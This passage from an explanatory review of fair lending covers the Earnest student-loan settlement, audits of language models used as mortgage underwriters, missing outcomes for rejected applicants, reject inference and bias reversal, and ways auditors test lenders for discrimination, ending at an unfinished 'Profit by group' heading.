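Human decisions may still add to the gap. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers have less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. A model trained to copy those officers could reproduce this difference. The gap in access is smaller where lenders use automated underwriting, though the gap in cost is slightly larger. Overall, differences in cost are close to zero, so they are probably a minor cause of default in today's American mortgage market. Price differences could matter more for loans whose interest rates vary widely.

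### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations is an American company that mainly makes and refinances private student loans. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, contains the details. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Because the two sides settled, no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

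The attorney general alleged that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override its models' recommendations on approval and price. Company policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception. A five-page appendix listed factors for underwriters to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. A single adjustment could move an applicant above or below the approval threshold, and some people with similar finances allegedly got different results.

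Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and started making new ones in 2019. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed its model for new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have learned from the underwriters' choices even though their discretion ended in 2018.

The refinancing model began as a scorecard, with inputs and weights that staff believed would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a government figure for the share of borrowers from a particular college who default on their loans. A graduate of a college with a high rate could score lower than someone with the same finances from another college. The attorney general alleged that this input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

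The cohort default rate may well help to predict default, but it measures how other people from the same college repaid. If many of them had little family wealth or earned less because of discrimination, those disadvantages would worsen the score of an applicant who had experienced neither. If the colleges differ in the racial makeup of their students, the rate is also a proxy for race, so removing race from the application would not have removed the disparity.

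Earnest also had a knockout rule based on immigration status. Until 30 June 2023, it automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence), before they could submit a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. Staff had written this rule, so retraining the credit model would not have fixed the alleged problem.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact and sometimes gave rejected applicants the wrong reasons. Staff chose the reasons from a menu, and when it left out educational inputs such as the cohort default rate, they picked another reason. The agreement does not give approval rates by race or the number of people affected, so readers cannot judge the size of the alleged disparities.

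Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings in its models. It also agreed to end the immigration rule and to ensure that its models do not replicate it. A model trained on decisions made under the old rule could otherwise learn to reject people without green cards. The company must test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, keep records of its decisions for four years, and set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms. It must also send the attorney general an initial compliance report, then annual reports for three years.

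### Language models as underwriters

A large language model can reflect past lending decisions even if its training data includes no bank loan files. Developers first train it to predict text from websites, books and other sources, which may include prejudice and descriptions of how lenders behave. They then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Because no lender chose an outcome for the model to predict, such as default, it is hard to know what it has learned about borrowers.

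Banks do not normally let a language model approve loans by itself. Researchers still test models in this role, partly because the results are easy to measure and partly because a lender might use one to summarise documents or advise an underwriter. A typical audit gives the model two applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race, so any consistent difference in its answers must come from that sign.

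*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) was an early audit of this kind. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to recommend whether to approve each application and at what interest rate.

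*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. The researchers found similar patterns across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

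The gap was much smaller when the researchers only hinted at race. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report in slides also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* that names associated with Black people lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Naming a city with a large Black population did not significantly change approvals but raised rates by 0.06 points.

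In another test, the researchers used 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. When they told the model the borrower's race, it recommended interest rates for Black borrowers that were 0.43 points higher than for white borrowers with similar credit scores and debts. When they left race out, the difference was about 0.06 points and not statistically significant. Leaving it out removed most of the gap, probably because the remaining information revealed little about race. Black and white borrowers missed payments at similar rates, although the estimate is imprecise.

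In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five publicly downloadable models on 197 simulated mortgage applications. They first stated the applicant's race, then replaced it with a university, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, which has very few Black students. The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants, or Howard graduates, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

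| Model | Race stated | University stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

For comparison, a study of real mortgages that Cook and Kazinnik cite found a racial gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar financial details. Three of the five models showed a larger gap even when they were given only the university. But the two universities also differ in other ways, such as religion, so race may not explain the whole difference.

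All these results come from models that are at least two years old, and newer ones can behave differently. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 recent models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. On average, they rated Black applicants 0.94 points higher than white applicants with the same finances, and women 0.53 points higher than men. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 75.87. Fourteen of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than white applicants.

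These differences are small, though one point could decide the result for an applicant near a cut-off. Chupilkin's applicants all had a full-time job, savings, a credit score of 680 and no recent late payments. The experiment therefore does not show how the newer models treat weaker applications, where Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps.

Hiring audits show a similar change over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each model on 24,024 pairs of résumés. GPT-3.5 selected white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants by 0.7 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference.

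Even a single model can pass one lending audit and fail another. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% with Black-associated names. Llama 3.1 8B also showed no significant difference between the two groups. The models still represented the names' racial associations internally, so equal approvals with one prompt do not guarantee the same result with another.

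Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in *Hidden in the Reasons*, an audit by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026). They started with real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. For each one, they made a second version with figures from a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and the paired neighbourhoods had similar incomes. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models, using four different prompts.

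With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's denial rate was on average 12.0 percentage points higher for the minority-neighbourhood version than for the white-neighbourhood version. The largest gap was in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions. The average gaps were 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

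The results probably differ partly because the prompts contained different information. Tripathy and Buckmann included a credit score, while Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores and listed the neighbourhood's minority share alongside income and debt. A model with less financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. Cook and Kazinnik's results offer mixed support for this. Adding other financial details to prompts that had given only race and a credit score cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap in interest rates from 59 basis points to 5, but raised the larger Llama model's gap from 13 to 32.

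Telling a model to be fair has also had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the neighbourhood, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking the models to act as fair-lending examiners increased Llama's gap to 14.1 points. Agarwal and colleagues did not use each model's usual message format, which may have changed how the models responded to these instructions.

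The models' reasons for denial overlapped little with those of the lenders who had denied the applications, so the models were not simply copying the lenders. Most of the extra reasons they produced for minority neighbourhoods were ones the lender had not cited. The finance model listed credit history as a reason more often in these neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

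Mistral denied the minority-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions of applications at nearly equal rates, but it gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application involving a Hispanic neighbourhood, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. An applicant who receives that answer has nothing specific to correct or dispute.

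## Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

A lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. A bank can train its model to predict repayment rather than to imitate past loan officers, but it only has repayment data for the applicants those officers approved.

A lender may have no repayment outcome for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) analyses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans and rejected the other 337,277, so 86% of the applications have no repayment outcome. In 180,903 applications, the recorded credit score was below 660, the company's minimum at the time. None of these led to a loan, so LendingClub's records cannot show how many of these applicants would have repaid.

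### A gap in the scores

Suppose a bank's officers used to approve people in group A with a credit score of at least 600 and people in group B with a score of at least 680. The bank doesn't know whether people in group B who scored between the two cut-offs would have repaid. It now wants to lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and tries three models.

The first model ignores group membership, so it applies group A's repayment rates to group B. The second and third estimate group B's rates separately, which they can do without a group field if other inputs, such as postcode, reveal the group. The second extends group B's trend above 680 downwards in a straight line. The third, like many models built from decision trees, gives everyone in group B below 680 the same estimate as those just above it.

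| Score | Group A repaid | Group B repaid | Model 1's estimate for B | Model 2's estimate for B | Model 3's estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720–759 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 680–719 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 640–679 | 86% | No loans | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| 600–639 | 83% | No loans | 83% | 74% | 90% |

Model 2 rejects everyone in group B who scores between 600 and 639, while Models 1 and 3 approve them. As before, assume the bank gains £1,000 from each loan repaid and loses £4,000 on each default. If 83 of every 100 of these applicants would repay, Model 2 turns away 83 good borrowers and the bank misses out on £15,000 in profit. If only 70 would repay, the bank loses £50,000 by approving them under Models 1 and 3.

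A test on approved loans cannot show which of the three models is right about group B below 680. Group B has no loans in that range, and the models give the same estimates for group B above it. If they also give the same estimates for group A, they will get identical results on any set of held-back loans, even one with a million more loans from the same officers.

A fairness test that uses only approved loans can miss unfair rejections. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. The false-rejection rate is the extreme case, because among approved applicants it is zero in every group, however many good borrowers the bank has turned away.

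Missing outcomes can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the 5% of cases that each got most wrong. A logistic regression that gave defaults double weight in training had the lowest error on the loans LendingClub issued (0.661) but the highest on estimates for all applicants (0.813). On those estimates, an ordinary logistic regression had an error of 0.805 and a model made of many decision trees had 0.733. The figures for all applicants are less certain because they extend the pattern among LendingClub's borrowers to people unlike any of them.

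### Reject inference

Lenders use "reject inference" to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and loan officers approved 40, of whom 36 repaid. The estimated repayment rate for all 100 depends heavily on what the lender assumes about the other 60.

| Treatment of the 60 rejected people | Estimated repayment rate for all 100 | Assumption |
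|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, or fill in predicted outcomes | 90% | They would repay as often as accepted people with the same file |
| Count them as defaulters | 36% | None of them would have repaid |
| Let their odds of repaying differ by up to a factor of two | 85–93% | The difference is no larger than that |
| Allow any outcome | 36–96% | None |

The simplest method is to leave out the rejected applicants. It works if the data are "missing at random", meaning that the officer's decision gives no information about whether someone would repay beyond what is in their file. This assumption fails if the officers used information that never reached the file. For example, if they rejected people who had said on the phone that they were about to lose their jobs, the 60 rejected applicants would probably repay less often than the 40 approved ones.

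A bank can instead use its model of accepted borrowers to predict outcomes for the rejected ones, then train a new model on both groups. The larger dataset contains no new evidence, because the first model derived all 54 predicted repayments from the same 36 real ones.

Filled-in outcomes can also create a false gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender uses them to estimate the share of each group who would repay, the error in each group's estimate is its rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error for its rejected applicants. Suppose the lender rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and its predictions for rejected applicants are on average 10 percentage points too low in both groups. The estimated repayment rate is then 2 points too low for A and 6 points too low for B, which makes B look 4 points worse relative to A than it is.

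A third method gives more weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones. If officers approved 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, each accepted salaried person counts as 1.25 people and each accepted self-employed person as 5. Reweighting requires the missing-at-random assumption and overlap, which means every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. It cannot be used for group B below 680, because nobody in that range was accepted. If officers approved only one in a hundred applicants of some kind, a single borrower's missed payments would count as those of a hundred people.

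Counting rejected applicants as defaulters assumes that the loan officers never turned down a good borrower, which would mean the bank had made no false rejections.

Some methods use other evidence to estimate the missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson, for example, checked whether rejected mortgage applicants kept up payments on other loans. This assumes that people repay other loans, such as car loans, much as they would a mortgage, and it cannot help with applicants who have no other loans. Dobbie and colleagues compared lenient and strict loan examiners, which provides outcomes for applicants whom only some examiners would approve. If every examiner would reject applicants from group B with a score of 640, the comparison provides no data on their outcomes.

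A lender can also calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Mansouri limits how far the odds of repayment can differ between people with unknown outcomes and people with known ones. Accepted people in the example repaid at odds of 9 to 1. If the odds for rejected people are between half and twice as high, their repayment rate is between 82% and 95%, and a bank with an 80% threshold can safely approve them. With a factor of three, the lowest possible rate is 75%, so the bank cannot be sure they meet the threshold. The bank cannot tell from the data which factor is right, so it has to justify its choice in some other way.

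Mansouri tested this approach on LendingClub loans with known outcomes, hiding more than half of the outcomes in 20 different ways. If hidden outcomes were assumed to follow the same pattern as visible ones, the method ranked all 120 pairs of models but got 16 wrong. On the measure that used the worst 5% of cases, the method with the correct factor ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided.

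A lender may be able to improve its decisions without assuming anything about how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give a test that can sometimes show that the current rule could be improved. When it does, they can construct another rule that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates, whatever the rejected applicants' outcomes would have been. This is a mathematical result, and they are still working on applying it to real data.

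### When past discrimination raises a group's estimates

Discrimination in past approvals can make a model more favourable to the group that suffered it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this "bias reversal". Members of the disfavoured group had to be stronger applicants than others to get a loan, so those who got one repaid more often, and a model trained on their loans will rate the whole group more highly.

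Suppose all applicants in groups A and B have identical files, but loan officers phone each applicant to ask about their job and don't record the answer. In each group, a third have secure jobs and a 95% chance of repaying, a third have average jobs and an 85% chance, and a third have insecure jobs and a 45% chance. The true repayment rate is 75% in both groups. The officers require at least an 80% chance of repayment from group A and 90% from group B, so they approve group A applicants with secure or average jobs but only group B applicants with secure jobs.

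The table shows the result of training a model on these decisions with three different labels.

| Label | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, accepted applicants only | 90% | 95% |
| Officer's approval, all applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, with rejected applicants counted as defaulters | 60% | 32% |

With the first label, group B's estimate would have been 90% if the officers had treated both groups alike, and the discrimination raised it above that. With the other two labels, the discrimination lowered the estimate. The officers and applicants are the same in all three cases, so whether the model reverses or repeats the discrimination depends on the choice of label and sample.

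Rambachan and Roth's result requires that outcomes be available only for people the decision-maker selected. The decision-maker must also hold one group to a higher standard and have useful information that is missing from the data, like the phone calls in the example. The result still holds if the officers' judgement includes some random error, but other kinds of discrimination, such as decisions based on false stereotypes, could have different effects.

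Bias reversal can also fail when the recorded outcomes are biased, or when the model has no group field and cannot infer group membership from other inputs. In the second case, the disfavoured group's stronger results may raise the other group's estimates more than its own. The theorem also covers only combinations of inputs for which the officers approved someone, which excludes applicants in group B with scores between 600 and 680, because the officers always rejected them.

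Even when bias reversal occurs, the more favourable estimates are less accurate. In the example, the model gives both groups more than an 80% chance of repaying, so the bank would approve everyone with this file. Only 75% would repay, and the bank would lose an average of £250 per loan.

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory with records of police searches in New York between 2008 and 2013. Selection has the opposite effect from lending, because being searched is bad for the person selected. Police who are biased against Black people search more of them on weak suspicion and find contraband less often, so Black people look less risky in the resulting data. The researchers simulated different levels of police bias by treating some of the searches as if they had never happened. As the bias grew, a model trained on the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models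 trained on the other two labels put more of them there. The simulation supports the theory, but it cannot show how often a lender's data would meet the theory's conditions.

### How rejections build up over time

Once a bank starts using a model, the model's decisions determine which outcomes the next version can learn from. Suppose the bank chooses Model 2 and rejects everyone in group B with a score between 600 and 639. When it retrains the model two years later, it still has no outcomes for these people, so it has no new evidence for revising the estimate of 74%. An estimate that is too high is easier to correct. If the bank had chosen Model 3 and only 70% of these people had repaid, the defaults would have appeared in the new data.

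A rejection also affects the applicant's own credit record. Someone with little credit history applies for a credit card, and the bank turns them down because it has too little information to assess them. Without a card they have no payments to report, so the next lender sees the same short history and may make the same decision. A loan from a company that doesn't report to the main credit bureaus would not add to that history.

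*AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle among small businesses in emerging economies, but it cites earlier work for this and did not measure it. Many of these businesses have no audited accounts or borrowing history, so lenders consider them risky and continue to exclude them. In data on 611 loan applicants in Malaysia, adding six months of bank statements raised a model's AUC from 0.647 to 0.806. The test included only 37 applicants with a history of default, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

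More approvals do not always help a disadvantaged group, because a default damages the borrower's record too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined this with a simple model in which repaying a loan raises someone's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected change from getting a loan is

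75 × *p* − 150 × (1 − *p*)

The applicant gains points on average when *p*, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan profits on average only when *p* is above 80%. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore gain an average of 7.5 points from a loan, but the bank would lose money on average. At 60%, the applicant would lose an average of 15 points, and the bank would also lose money.

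A bank that only maximises profit would therefore never lower a group's average score in this model. A bank required to approve equal shares of two groups might lower the disadvantaged group's average, if it had to approve many people in that group whose chance of repaying was below two-thirds. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its gain on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal approval rates among people who would repay had roughly the same effect on Black borrowers' scores as maximising profit. When the loss was ten times the gain, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average.

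These results assume that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying, as Model 2 might, because some of the extra loans then go to people who should have had them anyway. Their model covers only one round of lending and leaves a rejected applicant's score unchanged, so it omits the cycle in which rejection keeps an applicant's credit file thin and leads to further rejections.

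Valdrighi and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending with missing outcomes. Each person had a score from 1 to 10, which rose by one when they repaid, fell by one when they defaulted and stayed the same when the lender rejected them. Among people who would repay, two groups' approval rates ended up 30 to 41 percentage points apart under four existing methods, three of which were designed to respect fairness or other constraints. The constrained methods still produced gaps this large partly because they measured fairness on accepted applicants, where the gap is always zero because everyone was approved.

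The researchers' method predicted the missing outcomes and encouraged the lender to accept a wider range of people, which made the predictions more reliable. It reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender's resources grew from 1,000 to only 1,246, compared with 1,625 to 1,630 under the others. A version of an older method that was given every outcome, including those of rejected people, produced a gap of 5 points and left the lender with 1,157. These figures come from a very simple simulated market, but they suggest that a lender can make up for much of the missing information by approving people it is unsure about.

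### Learning by taking chances

Exploration means approving some applicants whose prospects are uncertain to learn about them. The best evidence on it comes from hiring, where an employer never learns how well most rejected applicants would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used a large American company's recruitment records for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare two ways of choosing people for a first interview.

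The first was an ordinary supervised learning model, which picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second, an exploring model, added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose applicants A and B each have an estimated 20% chance. A resembles hundreds of people the company has interviewed, so the plausible range is 18% to 22%. B resembles only a few, so the range is 8% to 32%. The ordinary model ranks them equally. The exploring model ranks people by the top of the range, so it picks B, and the interview result improves its estimates for similar people.

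| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected far more people whom the company would hire than its recruiters did. However, supervised learning cut the Black and Hispanic share of those selected by more than half, while exploration more than doubled it. The exploration model's hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the supervised learning model's. It had no diversity target, and even without data on race, ethnicity or gender, it chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

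The hiring rates are estimates, because the models chose many people whom the company had never interviewed. Li and colleagues checked the estimates in three ways. In one check, they found that interviewed applicants with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired, while recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired. The rates in the table come from reweighting the interviewed applicants, which assumes that recruiters had no important information beyond the data. This is plausible here because they worked mainly from résumés and had not met the applicants.

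The third check used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters did not seem to be spotting hidden talent. Such hidden information is one of Rambachan and Roth's conditions, and its apparent absence may help to explain why a model trained on the outcomes of past interviews did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants.

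Being hired is only a proxy for being good at the job. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees, and both models' scores matched these better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. They tested exploration on past records, so the model that explored could learn only from people the company had interviewed. A company that used it for real interviews might get different results.

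### When the experiment is a loan

An unsuccessful interview takes up a few hours of a company's time, but a bank can lose thousands of pounds on an unsuccessful loan. Suppose the bank tests Model 2 by lending to 100 people in group B with scores between 600 and 639. If 74% repay, as the model predicts, the bank will lose about £30,000. If 83% repay, it will make £15,000 and learn that it has been turning away a profitable group of customers.

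One hundred loans may be too few for the bank to be confident that the true repayment rate is above its 80% threshold. If the true rate is 83%, the share who repay in a sample that size would usually be between 76% and 90%. With 1,000 loans the range narrows to about 81% to 85%, but the experiment will cost £300,000 if Model 2 is right. The bank also has to wait two years or more for the results, while an employer can learn the outcome of an interview within weeks.

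Choosing the right people can reduce the number an experiment needs. In one of Mansouri's tests, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty when he chose the most informative cases, but only 16% when he chose at random. The borrowers in this test had already received loans, so revealing their outcomes harmed nobody. A rejected applicant, however, has no repayment outcome until someone lends to them.

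The main ethical objection to approving applicants to find out whether they will repay is that borrowers share the risk. Under the scoring assumptions used by Liu and colleagues, people with a 74% chance of repaying would gain an average of 16.5 credit-score points from a loan, but 26 in every 100 would default and lose 150 points each. Applicants may also think they were approved because the bank expects them to repay. Because exploration favours the people the bank knows least about, a group that past lenders excluded may have more than its share of the defaults.

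If 83 of 100 such applicants would have repaid, refusing everyone also harms those 83, and the bank learns nothing that could help later applicants. Approving some applicants at random at least gives similar people the same chance, though a refusal is hard to explain to someone who lost the draw.

Valdrighi and colleagues accept that learning from live decisions may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and hope to adapt their method to historical data. They also tested a more cautious version, which rejected anyone the system would have approved less than 25% of the time. The gap between the groups was 5 points instead of 3, and the lender's resources rose to 1,326. Much of the benefit therefore remained without lending to the least promising applicants. A bank could limit the harm further by starting with small loans, although someone who repays £500 might still struggle with £5,000.

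## Testing whether a system treats groups unfairly

Auditors cannot directly compare a lender's false rejections between groups because they don't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They rely on indirect tests instead, such as comparing approval rates, decisions about similar applicants, default rates, profits, or the accuracy of the lender's scores. Two of these tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same loans.

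### Approval rates

Calculating the adverse impact ratio requires only the lender's decisions and each applicant's group. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that American mortgage lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants in 2018 and 2019. The approval rates were therefore 82% and 92%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.89. That looks nearly equal, but lenders rejected Black applicants at 2.25 times the rate of White applicants.

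Neither ratio accounts for creditworthiness, and in the mortgage data Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points lower than White applicants'. The ratios also depend on who applies. If a lender's staff talk people with low scores out of applying, the lender's approval rate rises even though it makes no more loans.

### Comparing similar applicants

A regression estimates how much a decision varies with race or sex among applicants with the same income, debts and other recorded details. The auditor needs data on everything the lender considered. If credit scores are missing from the data and differ between racial groups, for example, the estimated effect of race will include the effect of credit scores.

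Having all the inputs causes a different problem when a model makes the decisions. The model that copied prejudiced loan officers treated everyone with the same income and postcode alike, so a regression that included both would find no effect of group, even though the model approved 76% of group A and 44% of group B. A regression that included all of a model's inputs would also find no effect of race or sex for any other model that does not use them directly.

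Studies of American mortgages show how much the result depends on the data available. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains how the news organisation The Markup analysed 2.4 million applications from 2019. The reporters compared applicants on 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Other things being equal, Black applicants' odds of denial were 1.8 times as high as White applicants'. If lenders denied 8% of White applicants, they would deny about 13.5% of similar Black applicants.

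The public data did not include credit scores, which the government withholds to protect applicants' privacy, or the results of automated underwriting. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, objected to the missing scores and credit histories and to the exclusion of government-backed loans designed for people with lower scores and small deposits. The first objection is serious because the median score was 694 for Black applicants and nearly 60 points higher for White applicants. But it does not show that the whole gap in rejections would disappear if the reporters had accounted for scores.

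Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo could check this in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* because they had access to the confidential data. They studied nearly 9 million applications. The data included credit scores and the recommendations of the automated systems used for government-backed loans, which cannot use race or neighbourhood. The table shows how many percentage points more often lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

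| What the regression held constant | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, income and other details | 2 | 1 |

A study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points after similar adjustments, so the researchers conclude that lenders now comply better with the law.

The researchers also argue that the remaining gap overstates discrimination. The automated systems recommended approval 1.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants who looked the same in the data. Since the systems could not use race, the difference must come from something the researchers could not observe, such as savings. But for Hispanic and Asian applicants, this unexplained difference was close to zero, so it cannot account for their higher denial rates.

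Their other evidence comes from comparing lenders. The gaps were largest at lenders that were also strict with White applicants, and close to zero at the least strict lenders. We would expect this pattern if, for example, strict lenders required more savings and minority applicants had less. But it could also arise if strict lenders were more biased.

Other researchers using the fuller data also find gaps. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* describes a study by an FDIC economist, who found that denial rates were 2 to 3 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic applicants after adjustment. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities* describes higher denial rates for applicants of colour than for white applicants with the same income and credit score. Lewis-Faupel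 and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, call the remaining disparities "economically meaningful". Researchers disagree mainly about what causes the few points that remain after adjustment.

All these studies can miss harm that comes through the variables they hold constant. If a noisy credit score leads a bank to reject a good borrower, the rejection counts as explained in the regression. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo deliberately exclude this kind of harm and look only for disparate treatment. They also report that lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information the lenders could not verify. Some of these applicants may have been good borrowers whose documents were harder to check, or who got less help from staff.

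### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder described a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the inquiry that followed. The department, which regulates banks in the state, ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no violation of fair-lending law. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision for each complaint the department asked about, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

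The department did not publish the size of any gap or list the variables it held constant, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the test was. It did publish a likely explanation for the couples' experiences. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit files, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage. If the spouse named is more often the husband, women will tend to have thinner files and get lower limits, and a comparison of people with equivalent files will not count this as a disparity. The department also warned in its report that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

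The regression compared the bank's decisions, not how well customers later repaid. A model could treat a man and a woman with identical files the same way and still overestimate the woman's risk. An auditor needs repayment records to detect this.

### Default rates and a 10% cut-off

An auditor with repayment records might compare how often each group's borrowers default. If group B's borrowers default more often than group A's, that doesn't necessarily mean the lender has been more lenient with group B, even if the lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly.

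Suppose a lender approves anyone with less than a 10% risk of default. Group A has 50 applicants with a risk of 2% and 50 with 6%. Group B has 50 at 4% and 50 at 8%. The table also shows what would happen if the lender secretly used a 5% cut-off for group B.

| Group and cut-off | Approved | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 10% | 100 of 100 | 4% |
| Group B, 10% | 100 of 100 | 6% |
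| Group B, 5% | 50 of 100 | 4% |

The two groups' default rates differ when a lender uses the same cut-off for both, but are equal when a lender uses a stricter cut-off for group B. An auditor who relied on average default rates would therefore suspect the fair lender and clear the unfair one.

This problem is called inframarginality. The average includes borrowers well inside the cut-off, whose defaults don't show where the cut-off is. The borrowers who matter are the marginal ones, close to the cut-off. Dobbie and colleagues could study them because some loan examiners were stricter than others, but a lender that applies one automated rule to everyone has no such variation.

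Default is also an imperfect measure of what a loan costs the lender. A government guarantee may cover the loss, and a borrower who repays early pays less interest. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo give both as reasons not to treat default rates as a measure of profit in the mortgage market.

### Profit by group

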